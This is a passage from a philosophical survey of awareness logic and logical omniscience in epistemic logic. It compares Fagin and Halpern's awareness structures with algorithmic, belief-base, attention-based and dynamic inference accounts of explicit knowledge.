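This definition does not mention possible worlds, and a bad algorithm could output "Yes" for a falsehood. An algorithm is sound if "Yes" always comes with Lφ and "No" always comes with ¬Lφ. For a sound algorithm, one can recover Fagin and Halpern's definition by counting the agent as aware of φ whenever the output is "Yes" or "No":

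- If the output is "Yes", the agent is aware of φ, and Lφ is true because the algorithm is sound.
- If Lφ is true and the agent is aware of φ, the output is "Yes" or "No". It cannot be "No", since a sound algorithm outputs "No" only when Lφ is false. So it is "Yes".

Therefore Xφ ↔ Lφ ∧ Aφ, as before, but here the equivalence is a theorem and we know what puts a formula in the awareness set. This partly answers the complaint that "aware" is an empty label.

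Suppose a program tests whether a number is composite by trying to divide it by every smaller number from 2 up to a million. It outputs "Yes" if it finds a divisor and "?" otherwise. For 2¹¹ − 1, which is 2,047, it finds 23 and outputs "Yes". For 2⁶⁷ − 1 it outputs "?", because the smallest factor above 1 is 193,707,721. The program is sound and its data include everything needed to settle the question, but it does not explicitly know the answer. Soundness is a weak requirement, since a program that always outputs "?" is also sound. Halpern and colleagues connect expertise with how rarely an agent's algorithm outputs "?".

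This also accounts for the difficulty of decryption, which standard epistemic logic ignores. If two people receive the same encrypted message and only one has the key, both implicitly know what it says, but only the one with the key has a practical algorithm for reading it. In blackjack, an expert who counts the cards already played may have better data than a novice, and may also work out more from the same data.

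This approach requires specifying the agent's algorithm, which is sometimes unknown. Halpern and Pucella imagine Alice wondering whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. If Alice neither knows nor cares how Eve works, she can use an ordinary awareness structure, in which Eve is aware of the message's contents in some worlds but not in others.

An arbitrary awareness set can also mislead when treated as a description of what an agent can compute. Huang and Kwast, in *Awareness, Negation and Logical Omniscience*, report Kurt Konolige's distinction between using awareness as a filter and using it as a "derivator". An agent with a filter computes every consequence of its beliefs and then discards those outside the awareness set. An agent with a derivator never pursues a line of reasoning that passes through a sentence outside the set. Suppose an agent believes p, p → q and q → r,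 and its awareness set contains these formulas and r, but not q. The agent ends up believing r with the filter, but not with the derivator if the only way to derive r is through q.

Fagin and Halpern's definition works like the filter, because Lr and Ar are enough for Xr. That seems wrong for someone who has to reach r by reasoning but cannot get past q. Algorithmic knowledge avoids the problem, since a sound algorithm outputs "Yes" for r only if it has some way of reaching r.

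### Attending to it

Economists sometimes explain awareness as "being present in mind", a phrase that Schipper takes from Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini. Taken literally, this is a matter of attention. De Jager (2009), in *Now that you mention it, I wonder*, observes that at any moment we are aware of only a few of the possibilities around us, and describes Bo, who is eating someone else's allergy medicine. When her companion mentions side effects, she says she had assumed it would be all right, and then begins to wonder. Bo already understood what a side effect was but had not been thinking about side effects.

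If being aware of a formula means attending to it, awareness sets should be small. They cannot contain every formula built from a given set of atoms, because an agent attending to p would then also be attending to ¬p, ¬¬p, p ∧ p and infinitely many other formulas. An agent can also attend to φ without attending to the fact that it is doing so. Perhaps attending to a formula generally means attending to its parts. If so, explicit knowledge would again be closed under known implication. But Huang and Kwast, who discuss a similar condition for perception, note that people sometimes perceive a whole without perceiving its components.

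An agent can now fail to know things that it knows in the everyday sense. A woman who is not thinking about where she was born does not explicitly know where she was born, and someone in dreamless sleep explicitly knows nothing. That is acceptable if explicit knowledge is meant to be the knowledge an agent is currently using, but it is a strange account of knowledge in general. The framework can also represent that Bo did not know the pills were safe, but not that she was acting as if they were. De Jager argues that one also has to specify how to treat the possibilities a person is not attending to, and uses assumptions like Bo's to do so.

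According to Elliott, having the concepts is the weakest of these kinds of awareness. Nobody can attend to a statement, deliberate about it or derive it without the concepts needed to entertain it. An agent who lacks one of those concepts therefore can't explicitly know the statement on any reading of awareness, but having them all isn't enough for explicit knowledge unless the agent also reasons perfectly.

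### Axioms for agents who know what they are aware of

The logic of general awareness has no axioms about A alone, but there are many once atoms generate awareness. Halpern (2001), in *Alternative Semantics for Unawareness*, gave complete axiom systems for this case, including one without L, which used an extra rule of inference. Halpern and Rêgo (2008), in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, showed that this rule was unnecessary.

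The structures in question meet two further conditions. The accessibility relation is the kind that gives S5, and agents know what they are aware of, meaning that an agent's awareness set is the same at any two worlds connected by its accessibility relation. The axioms that mention awareness are:

- **Knowledge requires awareness:** Xφ → Aφ.
- **Symmetry:** Aφ ↔ A¬φ. Anyone who can think that penicillin kills bacteria can also think that it does not.
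- **Conjunction:** A(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ Aφ ∧ Aψ.
- **Reflection on knowledge and awareness:** Aφ ↔ AXφ and Aφ ↔ AAφ.
- **Awareness introspection:** Aφ → XAφ. An agent who is aware of φ knows that it is.
- **Weak negative introspection:** (¬Xφ ∧ Aφ) → X¬Xφ. An agent who does not know φ knows that it does not, provided that it is aware of φ.

Explicit knowledge also obeys the truth axiom, positive introspection and the distribution axiom (closure under known implication, in the form proved above). If φ is a theorem, so is Aφ → Xφ. This weaker rule replaces the rule that every agent knows every theorem.

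Deriving weak negative introspection shows how unawareness changes S5. Suppose the agent is aware of φ at w but does not explicitly know it. Then Lφ is false at w, so φ is false at some accessible world w′. In an S5 model, w′ is also accessible from every world that the agent considers possible at w. So Lφ and Xφ are both false at all of these worlds, which makes L¬Xφ true at w. Since ¬Xφ contains the same atoms as φ, the agent is also aware of ¬Xφ, so X¬Xφ is true at w.

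The last step fails if the agent is not aware of φ. An agent who is unaware of p does not know p, and cannot explicitly know that it does not know p, because that would require being aware of p. This separates unawareness from ordinary uncertainty. Zoe knows that she does not know whether there is a dog in her yard, whereas Iggy does not know that he does not know whether there are kangaroos on Cape York. In these structures the difference is sharp enough that one can define awareness in terms of explicit knowledge.

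The axioms describe people who have a limited vocabulary but can reason without limit, and several of them would be odd on the other readings of awareness. Symmetry holds for someone who can settle questions in principle, but the algorithm for testing numbers violates it if it outputs "Yes" for "2,047 is composite" and "?" for the negation. Awareness reflection, Aφ → AAφ, is implausible if awareness means attention.

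### Being aware that something is so

In ordinary English, "aware" often takes a that-clause, and someone can be aware that the shop is closed only if it is closed. Elliott equates being aware that φ with knowing φ, and distinguishes it from being aware of a proposition, which is more like being aware of an idea or an argument.

Fagin and Halpern's operator A means "aware of", not "aware that". An agent can be aware of a false statement, and under symmetry it is aware of a statement exactly when it is aware of its negation. "Aware that" cannot obey symmetry, because anyone who was aware that the shop was closed would then also be aware that it was not closed, and both would have to be true.

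Some philosophers distinguish being aware that something is so from knowing it. Paul Silva's *Awareness and the Substructure of Knowledge* (2023) argues that a person can be aware of a fact without knowing it, and that awareness of facts is the more basic state, from which one can explain knowledge. Fagin and Halpern, who hold that knowledge requires awareness, use the word in a different sense. For Silva, someone who is aware of a fact is already in touch with a truth and so at least part of the way to knowing it. Being aware of a statement in Fagin and Halpern's sense brings a person no closer to knowing that it is true, because all the evidence has to come from L.

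### Can anyone know something they are unaware of?

Halpern's system with L contains the axiom ¬Aφ → L¬Aφ, which has no counterpart for explicit knowledge. An agent unaware of φ implicitly knows that it is unaware of φ. In the example of the firm, the owner has never thought of the innovation, but he implicitly knows that he is unaware of it.

Schipper finds implicit knowledge without awareness very hard to interpret, and doubts whether it is any kind of knowledge when the agent lacks the concept. He compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. Economists care about knowledge that can guide a person's decisions and that could in principle be tested by observing their choices, and implicit knowledge of this sort meets neither condition. Some writers answer that it is what the agent would know if it became aware of the statement.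 Schipper objects that becoming aware may change the agent's state of mind, so what the agent then knows explicitly may not match what it implicitly knew before.

That objection seems right, but the Newton example is weaker than it looks. Newton would implicitly know the theory of relativity only if his information ruled out every world where it is false, which it did not. The logic also implies that nobody could sensibly say what Schipper's Newton says. To know Lp ∧ ¬Ap explicitly, an agent would have to be aware of this formula and therefore of p, which would make ¬Ap false. But a sentence like "it is raining and I do not know it" may be true of someone even though nobody can knowingly say it about themselves.

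Halpern and colleagues offer a more direct defence, treating implicit knowledge as something a system's designer ascribes to agents from outside, without supposing that the agents compute it or could answer questions about it. Suppose one computer keeps sending a message to another until it receives an acknowledgement. Before then, it may receive something from a third computer that could only have been sent if the first message had arrived. It then implicitly knows that its message arrived, but usually keeps sending it anyway. The designer can see from this implicit knowledge that the computer has enough information to stop earlier, but needs to consider its explicit knowledge to predict what it will do.

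Elliott likewise does not object to counting everything that follows from Iggy's beliefs as their informational content in a broad sense. In that sense, Iggy's belief that it is raining contains the information that it is raining or there are kangaroos on Cape York. But Elliott also wants a narrower notion, limited to what Iggy has the concepts to represent, because Iggy could never reach the rest by reasoning with the concepts he has.

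Van Ditmarsch and colleagues found a formal reason for caution about implicit knowledge, L. Take two models with the same three worlds s, t and u, where only t is accessible from s and only u from t. In both, the agent is aware of p only at s, and the models differ only in whether p is true at u. Since the agent is unaware of p at t, the value of p at u should make no difference from its point of view. Yet at s the agent explicitly knows Lp only in the model where p is true at u. If the language has X and A as its basic operators and leaves out L, no formula distinguishes the two models at s. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues are therefore willing to regard implicit knowledge as "a mere technical background notion", though Schipper observes that the accessibility relation still represents it.

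Schipper limits his objection to awareness generated by atoms. He allows that implicit knowledge may to some extent be present in the mind when an agent falls short of omniscience in other ways. Mersenne, for example, could understand the statement that his number was composite, and could have reached it by doing enough multiplication with the rules he already had in mind. By contrast, no amount of calculation would lead Iggy to a thought about kangaroos.

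## Does an agent know a conclusion because it is aware of it and the conclusion follows?

Fagin and Halpern define explicit knowledge as implicit knowledge plus awareness (Xφ ↔ Lφ ∧ Aφ). The definition requires no connection between the two, so an agent can meet both conditions without having worked out that φ is true.

In 2007 Parikh objected to this kind of account using Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it is true at every possible world. Mathematicians had been thinking about it since 1742 and still nobody knew then whether it was true, so unawareness was not the reason they did not know it.

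### A conclusion without its premises

The trouble is not limited to hard theorems. The following formula is valid in every awareness structure:

Lφ ∧ L(φ → ψ) → (Aψ → Xψ)

1. Suppose Lφ and L(φ → ψ) are true at w. By the distribution axiom for L, Lψ is true at w too.
2. Suppose Aψ is also true at w. By the definition, Lψ and Aψ together give Xψ.

Neither step uses Aφ or A(φ → ψ), so the agent may never have thought of either premise. The similar principle (Xφ ∧ X(φ → ψ) ∧ Aψ) → Xψ at least requires the agent to know both premises explicitly.

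Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, illustrate the problem with a geometry exam. Two students, a and b, look at a diagram and answer the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" The proof needs three facts from their lessons:

- The sides of a triangle with angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees are in the ratio 1 : √3 : 2.
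- An exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles that are not next to it.
- Angles opposite equal sides are equal.

The last step of the proof has three premises. Let e be "the sides DA and DC are equal", s be "the angles DAC and DCA add up to 60 degrees", and f be "angles opposite equal sides of a triangle are equal". The angles DAC and DCA are equal by e and f, and they add up to 60 degrees by s, so each is 30 degrees. This gives the conclusion t, "angle x is 30 degrees".

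Both students have learned all three facts and can see the diagram, so both implicitly know e, s, f and (e ∧ s ∧ f) → t. Student a has everything in mind. Student b is unaware of the fact about exterior angles, and therefore never arrives at s. But she is aware of t, because the question mentions it. (If the question had been "What is angle x?", she might not have been.)

Since L is closed under consequence, both students implicitly know t. Both are also aware of t, so they explicitly know it by Fagin and Halpern's definition. That is right for a but wrong for b, who cannot derive t because she is missing a step. Even if she guessed "yes", she would not know t.

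### Worlds that the student cannot tell apart

Kubono and Tojo keep L unchanged, let atoms generate awareness, and change the definition of X. They start from the idea that unawareness makes some worlds look the same. Two worlds are indistinguishable in this sense if the agent is aware of the same atoms at both and each of those atoms has the same truth value at both, even if the worlds differ in atoms the agent is unaware of.

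Their model of the exam has three worlds. The actual world is w.

| World | e | s | f | t | Accessible worlds (both students) | Worlds that look the same to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | true | true | true | true | w | w, v |
| v | true | false | true | true | v, u | w, v |
| u | true | false | true | false | v, u | u |

The premise s is false at v, so the last step of the proof is not available there, and neither student's information settles whether t is true. That is why v and u are accessible from each other.

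The new definition combines the two relations. Xφ is true at w if and only if the agent is aware of φ and φ is true at every world reachable from w by any number of steps, where each step goes to an accessible world or to one that looks the same to the agent.

Student b can go from w to v, because she is unaware of s, and from v to u, where t is false. So she does not explicitly know t, although Lt and At are both true of her at w. Student a is aware of s and can therefore tell w from v. She can reach only w, where t is true, so she explicitly knows t.

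Most of the principles for awareness generated by atoms survive this change:

- Xφ implies Lφ and Aφ, though Lφ and Aφ together no longer imply Xφ.
- The truth axiom, positive introspection and weak negative introspection still hold for X.
- An agent explicitly knows every valid formula it is aware of. If φ → ψ is valid, an agent who explicitly knows φ and is aware of ψ explicitly knows ψ.
- For an agent who is aware of every atom, explicit and implicit knowledge coincide.

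The problematic formula, Lφ ∧ L(φ → ψ) → (Aψ → Xψ), is no longer valid. Kubono and Tojo also list (¬Lφ ∧ Aφ) → X¬Lφ as valid, but their model is a counterexample. At v, student b is aware of t but does not implicitly know it. However, v looks the same to her as w, where she does implicitly know t. So at v she can't explicitly know that she lacks this implicit knowledge.

We can translate any formula of the old logic into the new one by replacing each old Xφ with Lφ ∧ Aφ, but we cannot translate every new formula back. Suppose we delete v and u from the model. No formula of the old logic changes its truth value at w, because neither world was accessible from w for either student. But b now explicitly knows t in the new sense, since no world where t is false remains. Kubono and Tojo use a pair of models like these to prove that their language is more expressive. They also give a complete set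 of axioms, borrowing some from the logic of common knowledge (what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on), because the combined relation also allows any number of steps.

### Being aware of the grounds

Deleting v and u also shows how much the repair depends on the choice of worlds. The modeler has to include a world like v, which is geometrically impossible: DA and DC are equal there, angles opposite equal sides are equal, and x is 30 degrees, yet the two angles do not add up to 60. The model can include v only because it treats these four statements as logically independent atoms.

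If the missing step were instead a formula built from atoms b was aware of, any two worlds that looked the same to her would agree on that step. The repair therefore does not cover Mersenne's case, since he had all the concepts he needed. Kubono and Tojo accept this limit and set aside the chess player who knows the rules perfectly but overlooks a checkmate, because that failure comes from the size of the search.

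They motivate the new definition with the view that someone who claims to know a conclusion by inference must have derived it only from statements they are aware of. This view is close to internalism in epistemology, which holds that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer. Fernández-Fernández (2019), in *Awareness Logic*, argues that internalism gives awareness logic the philosophical foundation it has lacked.

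But the new definition applies to all knowledge, including knowledge that does not come from inference. Suppose Zoe hears her hen only because a window is open, though she has never thought about the window. With the window closed, she would have heard nothing and could not have told whether the hen was there. If the only atom she is aware of is "there is a hen in the yard", the actual world looks the same to her as one with a hen and a closed window. From that world she can reach one with no hen, so by the new definition she does not explicitly know that there is a hen, though most people would say she does. Adding the atom "there is clucking" to the model and to her awareness set restores her knowledge, because that atom is true at the actual world and false at the other two. So the definition requires agents to be aware of their evidence even when they simply hear something. An internalist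 may accept that, but it seems too strict for someone who knows there is a hen without thinking about the sound.

It is also too lenient in another way. Fernández-Fernández takes the internalist condition from B. J. C. Madison, who holds that one must not only be aware of one's grounds but also appreciate that they bear on what one believes. A third student might have all three facts and every intermediate step in mind but not yet have put them together. Her awareness set would be the same as student a's, so she too would explicitly know that x is 30 degrees. Kubono and Tojo exclude her by assumption, since they say that they are describing students who have finished reasoning, but nothing in the model distinguishes her from student a.

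### Accepting the conclusion

Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, starts from people like this third student. Someone working on a problem has to be aware of it and uncertain about its solution. Suppose a mathematician explicitly believes the finitely many axioms of second-order Peano arithmetic and is trying to find out whether φ follows from them. If it does, she implicitly believes φ, and she is certainly aware of it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she then already explicitly believes φ and has nothing left to find out.

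Giordani's other case is the logician Gottlob Frege, who based arithmetic on a principle called Law V before Bertrand Russell showed that it leads to a contradiction. Like Mersenne's contradictory beliefs, a belief in Law V fits an awareness structure only if the believer considers no world possible. Frege would then also have explicitly believed every other statement he was aware of, including any plain contradictions.

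Giordani instead takes explicit belief as basic. An agent has a database of formulas it holds true. It explicitly believes φ if φ is in the database, and implicitly believes φ if φ is true at every world where the database is true. It is aware of φ if it explicitly believes φ, explicitly believes ¬φ, or explicitly believes that it believes neither. The mathematician can now be in doubt about φ even though φ follows from her axioms, and Frege's database can contain Law V without containing an outright contradiction.

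This logic is also meant to answer a second objection, that implicit belief (L) has no connection with what the agent explicitly believes. In an awareness structure, we can take any atom outside the awareness set and make it true at exactly the accessible worlds. The agent then implicitly believes the atom, even if it doesn't follow from the agent's explicit beliefs. This is a good objection if implicit belief is supposed to be whatever follows from explicit belief. It matters less if L describes information that a designer ascribes to a system from outside, as Halpern and colleagues suggested.

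Giordani restores the connection partly by stipulation. Every database contains a special formula that stands for its entire content, and a database can consist of that formula alone. One can then choose more or less freely the worlds where the formula is true, and this choice determines the agent's implicit beliefs. Giordani uses such databases to prove that the new logic contains the standard logic of belief.

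Davide Grossi and Fernando Velázquez-Quesada describe the mathematician's situation by separating being aware *of* a statement from being aware *that* it is true. Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada develop this distinction in *Awareness of and awareness that*. An agent is aware of φ if it entertains φ, whether or not it has an opinion about φ's truth. Awareness of φ depends only on the atoms in φ. An agent is aware that φ if it has accepted φ as true. Explicit knowledge requires both kinds of awareness.

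In this logic, an agent can explicitly know φ and φ → ψ, be aware of ψ, and still not know ψ. For example, someone trying to prove a theorem may have accepted its hypotheses and be aware of its conclusion, but not yet have accepted the conclusion. Conversely, a woman who is not thinking about where she was born has accepted the fact but is not entertaining it. That describes her better than saying only that she does not explicitly know it.

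Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada use a collection of sets of worlds to represent what an agent has accepted, as in the strict version of neighbourhood semantics, so acceptance is closed under logical equivalence. Let r again be the conjunction of the relevant rules of multiplication and c the statement that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite. Mersenne can accept r without accepting c, as he should. But c is true wherever r is, so r and r ∧ c are true at the same worlds, and if he accepts r he also accepts r ∧ c. Since he has all the concepts in c, he then explicitly knows that the rules hold and the number is composite, yet strangely does not explicitly know that the number is composite. Grossi and Velázquez-Quesada avoid this by representing what the agent has accepted as a set of formulas, which need not be closed under anything.

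### Computing awareness from beliefs

Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, objects that standard models do not specify where the worlds an agent considers possible come from. Someone building a robot can list the facts stored in its memory but cannot directly list these worlds. Lorini therefore starts with the agent's belief base, a set of formulas, and computes the accessible worlds as those where every formula in the base is true. One can also restrict them to worlds compatible with the agents' common ground, the information they all share.

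Lorini and Song compute awareness from the same base. The three notions are then:

- The agent explicitly believes φ if φ is in the base.
- It implicitly believes φ if φ is true at every accessible world.
- It is aware of φ if every atom in φ occurs somewhere in the base.

An agent who explicitly believes a formula also implicitly believes it and is aware of it, but an agent can have implicit belief and awareness without explicit belief. Suppose the base is {p, p → q}. The agent implicitly believes q, because q is true wherever both formulas are, and is aware of q, because q occurs in p → q. But the agent does not explicitly believe q, because q is not in the base. Fagin and Halpern could also represent an agent who explicitly knows p and p → q but not q, but only by making the agent unaware of q, which is odd for someone who knows a conditional that ends in q. Lorini and Song more naturally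 describe the agent as having q in mind but not yet having inferred it. Their description also fits longer inferences. With p₁, p₂, p₁ → p₃ and (p₂ ∧ p₃) → p₄ in the base, the agent is aware of p₄ but two steps away from explicitly believing it.

On this account, an agent is aware of an atom only if at least one of its explicit beliefs involves that atom. Lorini and Song accept that this rules out being aware of an idea by merely entertaining it. A student who reads "Is angle x 30 degrees?" and has no belief about that angle would count as unaware of the statement she has read. One could add the tautology t ∨ ¬t to her belief base to make her aware of it, but she hardly learned a tautology by reading the exam question.

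Lorini and Song also suggest a possible defence of Fagin and Halpern. They distinguish awareness based on relevance, which covers whatever the agent is thinking about, from awareness based on accessibility, which covers statements whose truth the agent can assess instantly. All the counterexamples involve the first kind. Student b, the student staring at the diagram and Giordani's mathematician are each thinking about a conclusion that they cannot yet assess. If awareness is based on accessibility, none of them is aware of the conclusion, so the definition correctly implies that none explicitly knows it.

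Parikh doubts that computational difficulty can explain ignorance of a single statement. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, some sound system has it as an axiom and proves it in one line. But that system doesn't help someone who has no reason to trust it, and Halpern, Moses and Vardi already required that the algorithm be the agent's own. So the defence succeeds, but it changes what the definition explains. If being aware of φ already includes being able to tell whether φ is true, the agent has done the reasoning before φ enters its awareness set, and the condition Lφ adds only that the answer is yes.

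### What the possible worlds contribute

Konolige (1986), in *What Awareness Isn't*, proposed a sentential view of belief, which describes an agent by the sentences it holds. He argued against Fagin and Halpern that an awareness set is already a list of sentences, and that the possible worlds they attach to it are unnecessary.

An awareness structure can represent any set of beliefs if the agent may consider no world possible, which gives this criticism a good deal of support. This result is part of a wider theorem that Halpern and Pucella trace to Wansing. For any finite set F of formulas, four quite different kinds of model can represent an agent whose explicit beliefs are exactly the formulas in F. If F is the set of Mersenne's beliefs, each kind of model gives a different representation of his failure to believe c.

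| Kind of model | How it represents beliefs F | Why Mersenne does not believe c |
|---|---|---|
| List of sentences | F is the list | c is not on the list |
| Awareness | F is the awareness set, and he considers no world possible | he is unaware of c |
| Impossible worlds | he considers one world possible, where exactly the formulas in F are true | he considers possible a world where the rules hold and c is not true |
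| Algorithm | his algorithm outputs "Yes" for exactly the formulas in F | his algorithm does not output "Yes" for c |

The impossible world contributes no more than the worlds in the awareness model do, since it is just F under another name.

The worlds do constrain an agent's explicit beliefs if the agent must consider at least one ordinary world possible, because those beliefs must then be consistent. Awareness and impossible worlds also differ under this requirement. Suppose that at w an agent considers only w′ possible, that p is true at w′, and that its awareness set is {Xp} at w and {p} at w′. At w′ the agent explicitly believes p, so at w it explicitly believes Xp. But at w it is not aware of p, so it does not explicitly believe p, and its belief that it does is false.

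No impossible-worlds model of the kind Halpern and Pucella consider can represent this agent. In their models, the agent considers the same worlds possible whichever world it is in. If Xp is true at an ordinary world among them, then p is true at all of them, so the agent believes p at w as well.

Konolige's criticism is therefore strongest against using awareness structures to describe one agent's explicit beliefs. It is weaker when one also wants to describe information the agent has but is not using, because a list of its beliefs omits that information. The belief-base account is a reasonable compromise, since it starts from a list, as Konolige would, and then uses the worlds to work out what follows from it.

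The theorem also shows that a model can match everything a person believes and still give the wrong reason for what they fail to believe. The awareness model and the algorithm can agree about all of Mersenne's beliefs. But if he had been unaware of c, someone could have helped him by asking whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 was composite. If he lacked a calculation, the question would have been useless, and he needed either the factors or a great deal of time. To choose between the two models, we have to ask what would have changed his mind, which requires a logic with operations that change awareness or add inferences. It is fairly clear that Mersenne lacked the calculation, since he had considered the number and put it on his list of primes.

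## How can an agent come to know what it could have derived?

An awareness structure describes Mersenne at a single moment, so it cannot express what would have changed his mind. Fagin and Halpern's version with time adds later moments but leaves out what he did in between. Dynamic epistemic logics represent such acts with formulas of the form [a]φ, which means "φ is true after the agent does a". For each act a, they define an operation that turns the model before the act into the model after it.

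### Considering, neglecting and observing

Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Inference, Promotion, and the Dynamics of Awareness*, find a gap in the principle that explicit knowledge is closed under known implication:

X(φ → ψ) → (Xφ → [ ]Xψ)

The premises give the agent only implicit knowledge of ψ, so it has to do something before it knows ψ explicitly. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada offer three operations on awareness structures:

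- **Considering χ**, written [+χ], adds χ to the awareness set at every world.
- **Neglecting χ**, written [−χ], removes χ from the awareness set at every world.
- **Observing χ**, written [!χ], deletes every world where χ is false and leaves the awareness sets alone. An agent can observe χ only if χ is true.

Suppose that Zoe's yard contains both a hen (p) and a dog (q), that she cannot rule out a yard with only a hen, and that her awareness set is empty. She knows p implicitly (Lp). When she considers p, she comes to know it explicitly (Xp), and when she then considers the formula Xp, she explicitly knows that she explicitly knows p. Next she sees the dog. Observing q deletes the world without a dog, and considering q then makes Xq true. If she finally neglects p, she loses her explicit knowledge of p but keeps her implicit knowledge of it. She also stops knowing that she explicitly knows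 p, because Xp is now false, although it is still in her awareness set.

The most important valid formula is Lφ → [+φ]Xφ, which means that an agent who implicitly knows φ only has to consider it to know it explicitly. This is why [+ψ] fills the gap in the principle above.

The logic also has a complete set of axioms, most of which move an operation inside a formula until it disappears. For example, [+χ]Lφ is equivalent to L[+χ]φ, and [+χ]Aφ is equivalent to Aφ unless φ is χ itself, since [+χ]Aχ is always true. Applying such equivalences repeatedly translates any statement about what the agent will know into a statement about the current model.

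With several agents, the effect of an operation depends on who notices it. If one agent considers p publicly, the others implicitly know that it has done so. If it considers p privately, they still implicitly believe that it has not. That belief is false, so L must stand for belief here rather than knowledge. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada also define unconscious neglect, after which an agent no longer has p in mind but implicitly believes that it does.

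However, considering a conclusion is not the same as inferring it. Suppose an agent explicitly knows p, p → q and q → r, and neither q nor r is in its awareness set. It implicitly knows r, so it explicitly knows r as soon as it considers r, even if it has never thought of q. If q and r are in its awareness set from the start, it already explicitly knows both. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada admit this drawback, which their logic shares with Fagin and Halpern's.

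### Two steps of inference

Velázquez Quesada (2011), in *Small steps in dynamics of information*, treats inference as a separate operation. The agent has a set of formulas and a set of rules, such as "from p and p → q, infer q". Applying a rule adds its conclusion to the agent's formulas wherever the agent has the rule and all its premises, and changes nothing elsewhere. An agent that has p and p → q but not this rule therefore cannot use it to infer q.

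Velázquez Quesada illustrates this with an example of van Benthem's. A waiter brings fish, meat and a vegetarian dish to a table of three, knowing that each person ordered a different one. He asks who ordered the fish and then who ordered the meat, and does not need to ask about the third dish. In standard epistemic logic, he knows where the last dish goes as soon as he hears the second answer, but in Velázquez Quesada's logic he still has to infer it.

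Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada add such steps to their logic of awareness and acceptance, which represents each accepted formula by a set of worlds. The operation [φ ↪ ψ] applies modus ponens once, inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Wherever the agent explicitly knows both premises, the operation adds the set of worlds where ψ is true to what the agent has accepted. It leaves awareness unchanged.

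An example model has eight worlds, one for each combination of truth values of p, q and r, and all three are true at the actual world. The agent is aware of all three atoms and has accepted only p, p → q and q → r. None of these formulas is true at exactly the same worlds as q or r, so the agent has accepted neither.

| Stage | Accepted formulas | Xq | Xr |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | p, p → q, q → r | false | false |
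| After [p ↪ q] | p, p → q, q → r, q | true | false |
| After [q ↪ r] | p, p → q, q → r, q, r | true | true |

So [p ↪ q][q ↪ r]Xr is true at the start. The order of the inferences matters. If the agent tries q → r first, it learns nothing, because it does not yet know q. It can then infer q, but it has to use q → r again to reach r.

The example needs more than one world. If the model contained only the actual world, p, q and r would all be true at the same set of worlds, and an agent who accepted p would thereby accept r.

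An inference can also destroy knowledge. The agent might explicitly know that it has not accepted q, but once it infers q, that is no longer true, so the agent no longer knows it. Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada therefore guarantee that the agent will know the conclusion of a modus ponens step only if the step does not affect whether the conclusion is true. Statements about hens and dogs meet this condition, but some statements about what the agent has accepted do not.

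### After some course of thought

In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, Duc objects to the usual strategy of weakening epistemic logic until agents are no longer omniscient. An agent that need not draw any conclusions may be "logically ignorant", and then we can predict very little about what it will do. Duc wants a logic in which agents do not automatically know the consequences of what they know but can work them out.

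One could name every step, as in the table. Duc decides against this because there are many equivalent choices of basic rules, and because we often care only about the result. Duc's logic instead has the formula ⟨F⟩φ, "φ is true after some course of thought", and [F]φ, "φ is true after every course of thought", where a course of thought consists of one or more steps. With X for explicit knowledge, its main axioms are:

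- **Modus ponens:** Xφ ∧ X(φ → ψ) → ⟨F⟩Xψ.
- **Memory:** Xφ → [F]Xφ. Thinking does not make the agent forget.
- **Logical truths:** ⟨F⟩Xφ, where φ is any instance of three standard axioms of propositional logic.
- **Introspection:** Xφ → ⟨F⟩XXφ.

The axioms for memory and introspection exclude formulas such as ¬Xq, which thinking can make false. The agent with p, p → q and q → r can now reach r as follows:

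1. Xp and X(p → q) are true, so ⟨F⟩Xq is true by the axiom for modus ponens.
2. By the axiom for memory, the agent still knows q → r after any course of thought. So some course of thought leads to a point where Xq and X(q → r) are both true.
3. The axiom for modus ponens also holds at that point, so from there a further course of thought leads to Xr.
4. One course of thought followed by another is itself a course of thought. Therefore ⟨F⟩Xr is true at the start.

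Without the axiom for memory, the agent might forget q → r while working out q.

If φ and ψ do not mention knowledge and ψ follows from φ in propositional logic, then Xφ → ⟨F⟩Xψ is a theorem. Xφ → Xψ is usually not a theorem; for example, an agent who knows φ ∧ ψ need not yet know φ. An agent may know no logical truths at a given moment, although it could come to know any of them by thinking.

Duc did not have a satisfactory semantics for this logic and left open whether its axioms capture every valid principle. Velázquez Quesada describes the models Duc gave for an earlier version, in which each world has a set of known formulas and leads to worlds where the agent knows more. Velázquez Quesada prefers operations that produce the next model from the present one, because Duc's models have to contain every path the agent's reasoning might take.

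### How much thought is too much?

⟨F⟩ puts no limit on how long the agent thinks. Suppose Mersenne had divided 2⁶⁷ − 1 by 2, 3, 4 and so on, at one division a minute without a break. He would have found the factor 193,707,721 after about 368 years. But every factor of this number is one more than a multiple of 134, so by trying only numbers of that form he would have found it in less than three years. He "could have derived" the answer in principle by either method, but the first would have taken longer than a lifetime.

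Duc argues in the 2001 thesis *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance* that counting only what an agent can derive in at most n steps draws no sharp line between obvious and difficult consequences, because the length of a proof depends on the proof system. The agent in the example needs two uses of modus ponens to reach r, but an agent with the rule "from φ, φ → ψ and ψ → χ, infer χ" needs only one step.

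In a static logic, if an agent always knows whatever follows in one step from what it knows, then it also knows whatever follows in two steps, and so on without end. Dynamic logics avoid this problem because each step leads to a new state, and the agent may stop at any of them. Duc concludes that we should let agents use all the rules of logic but limit how many times they can apply them.

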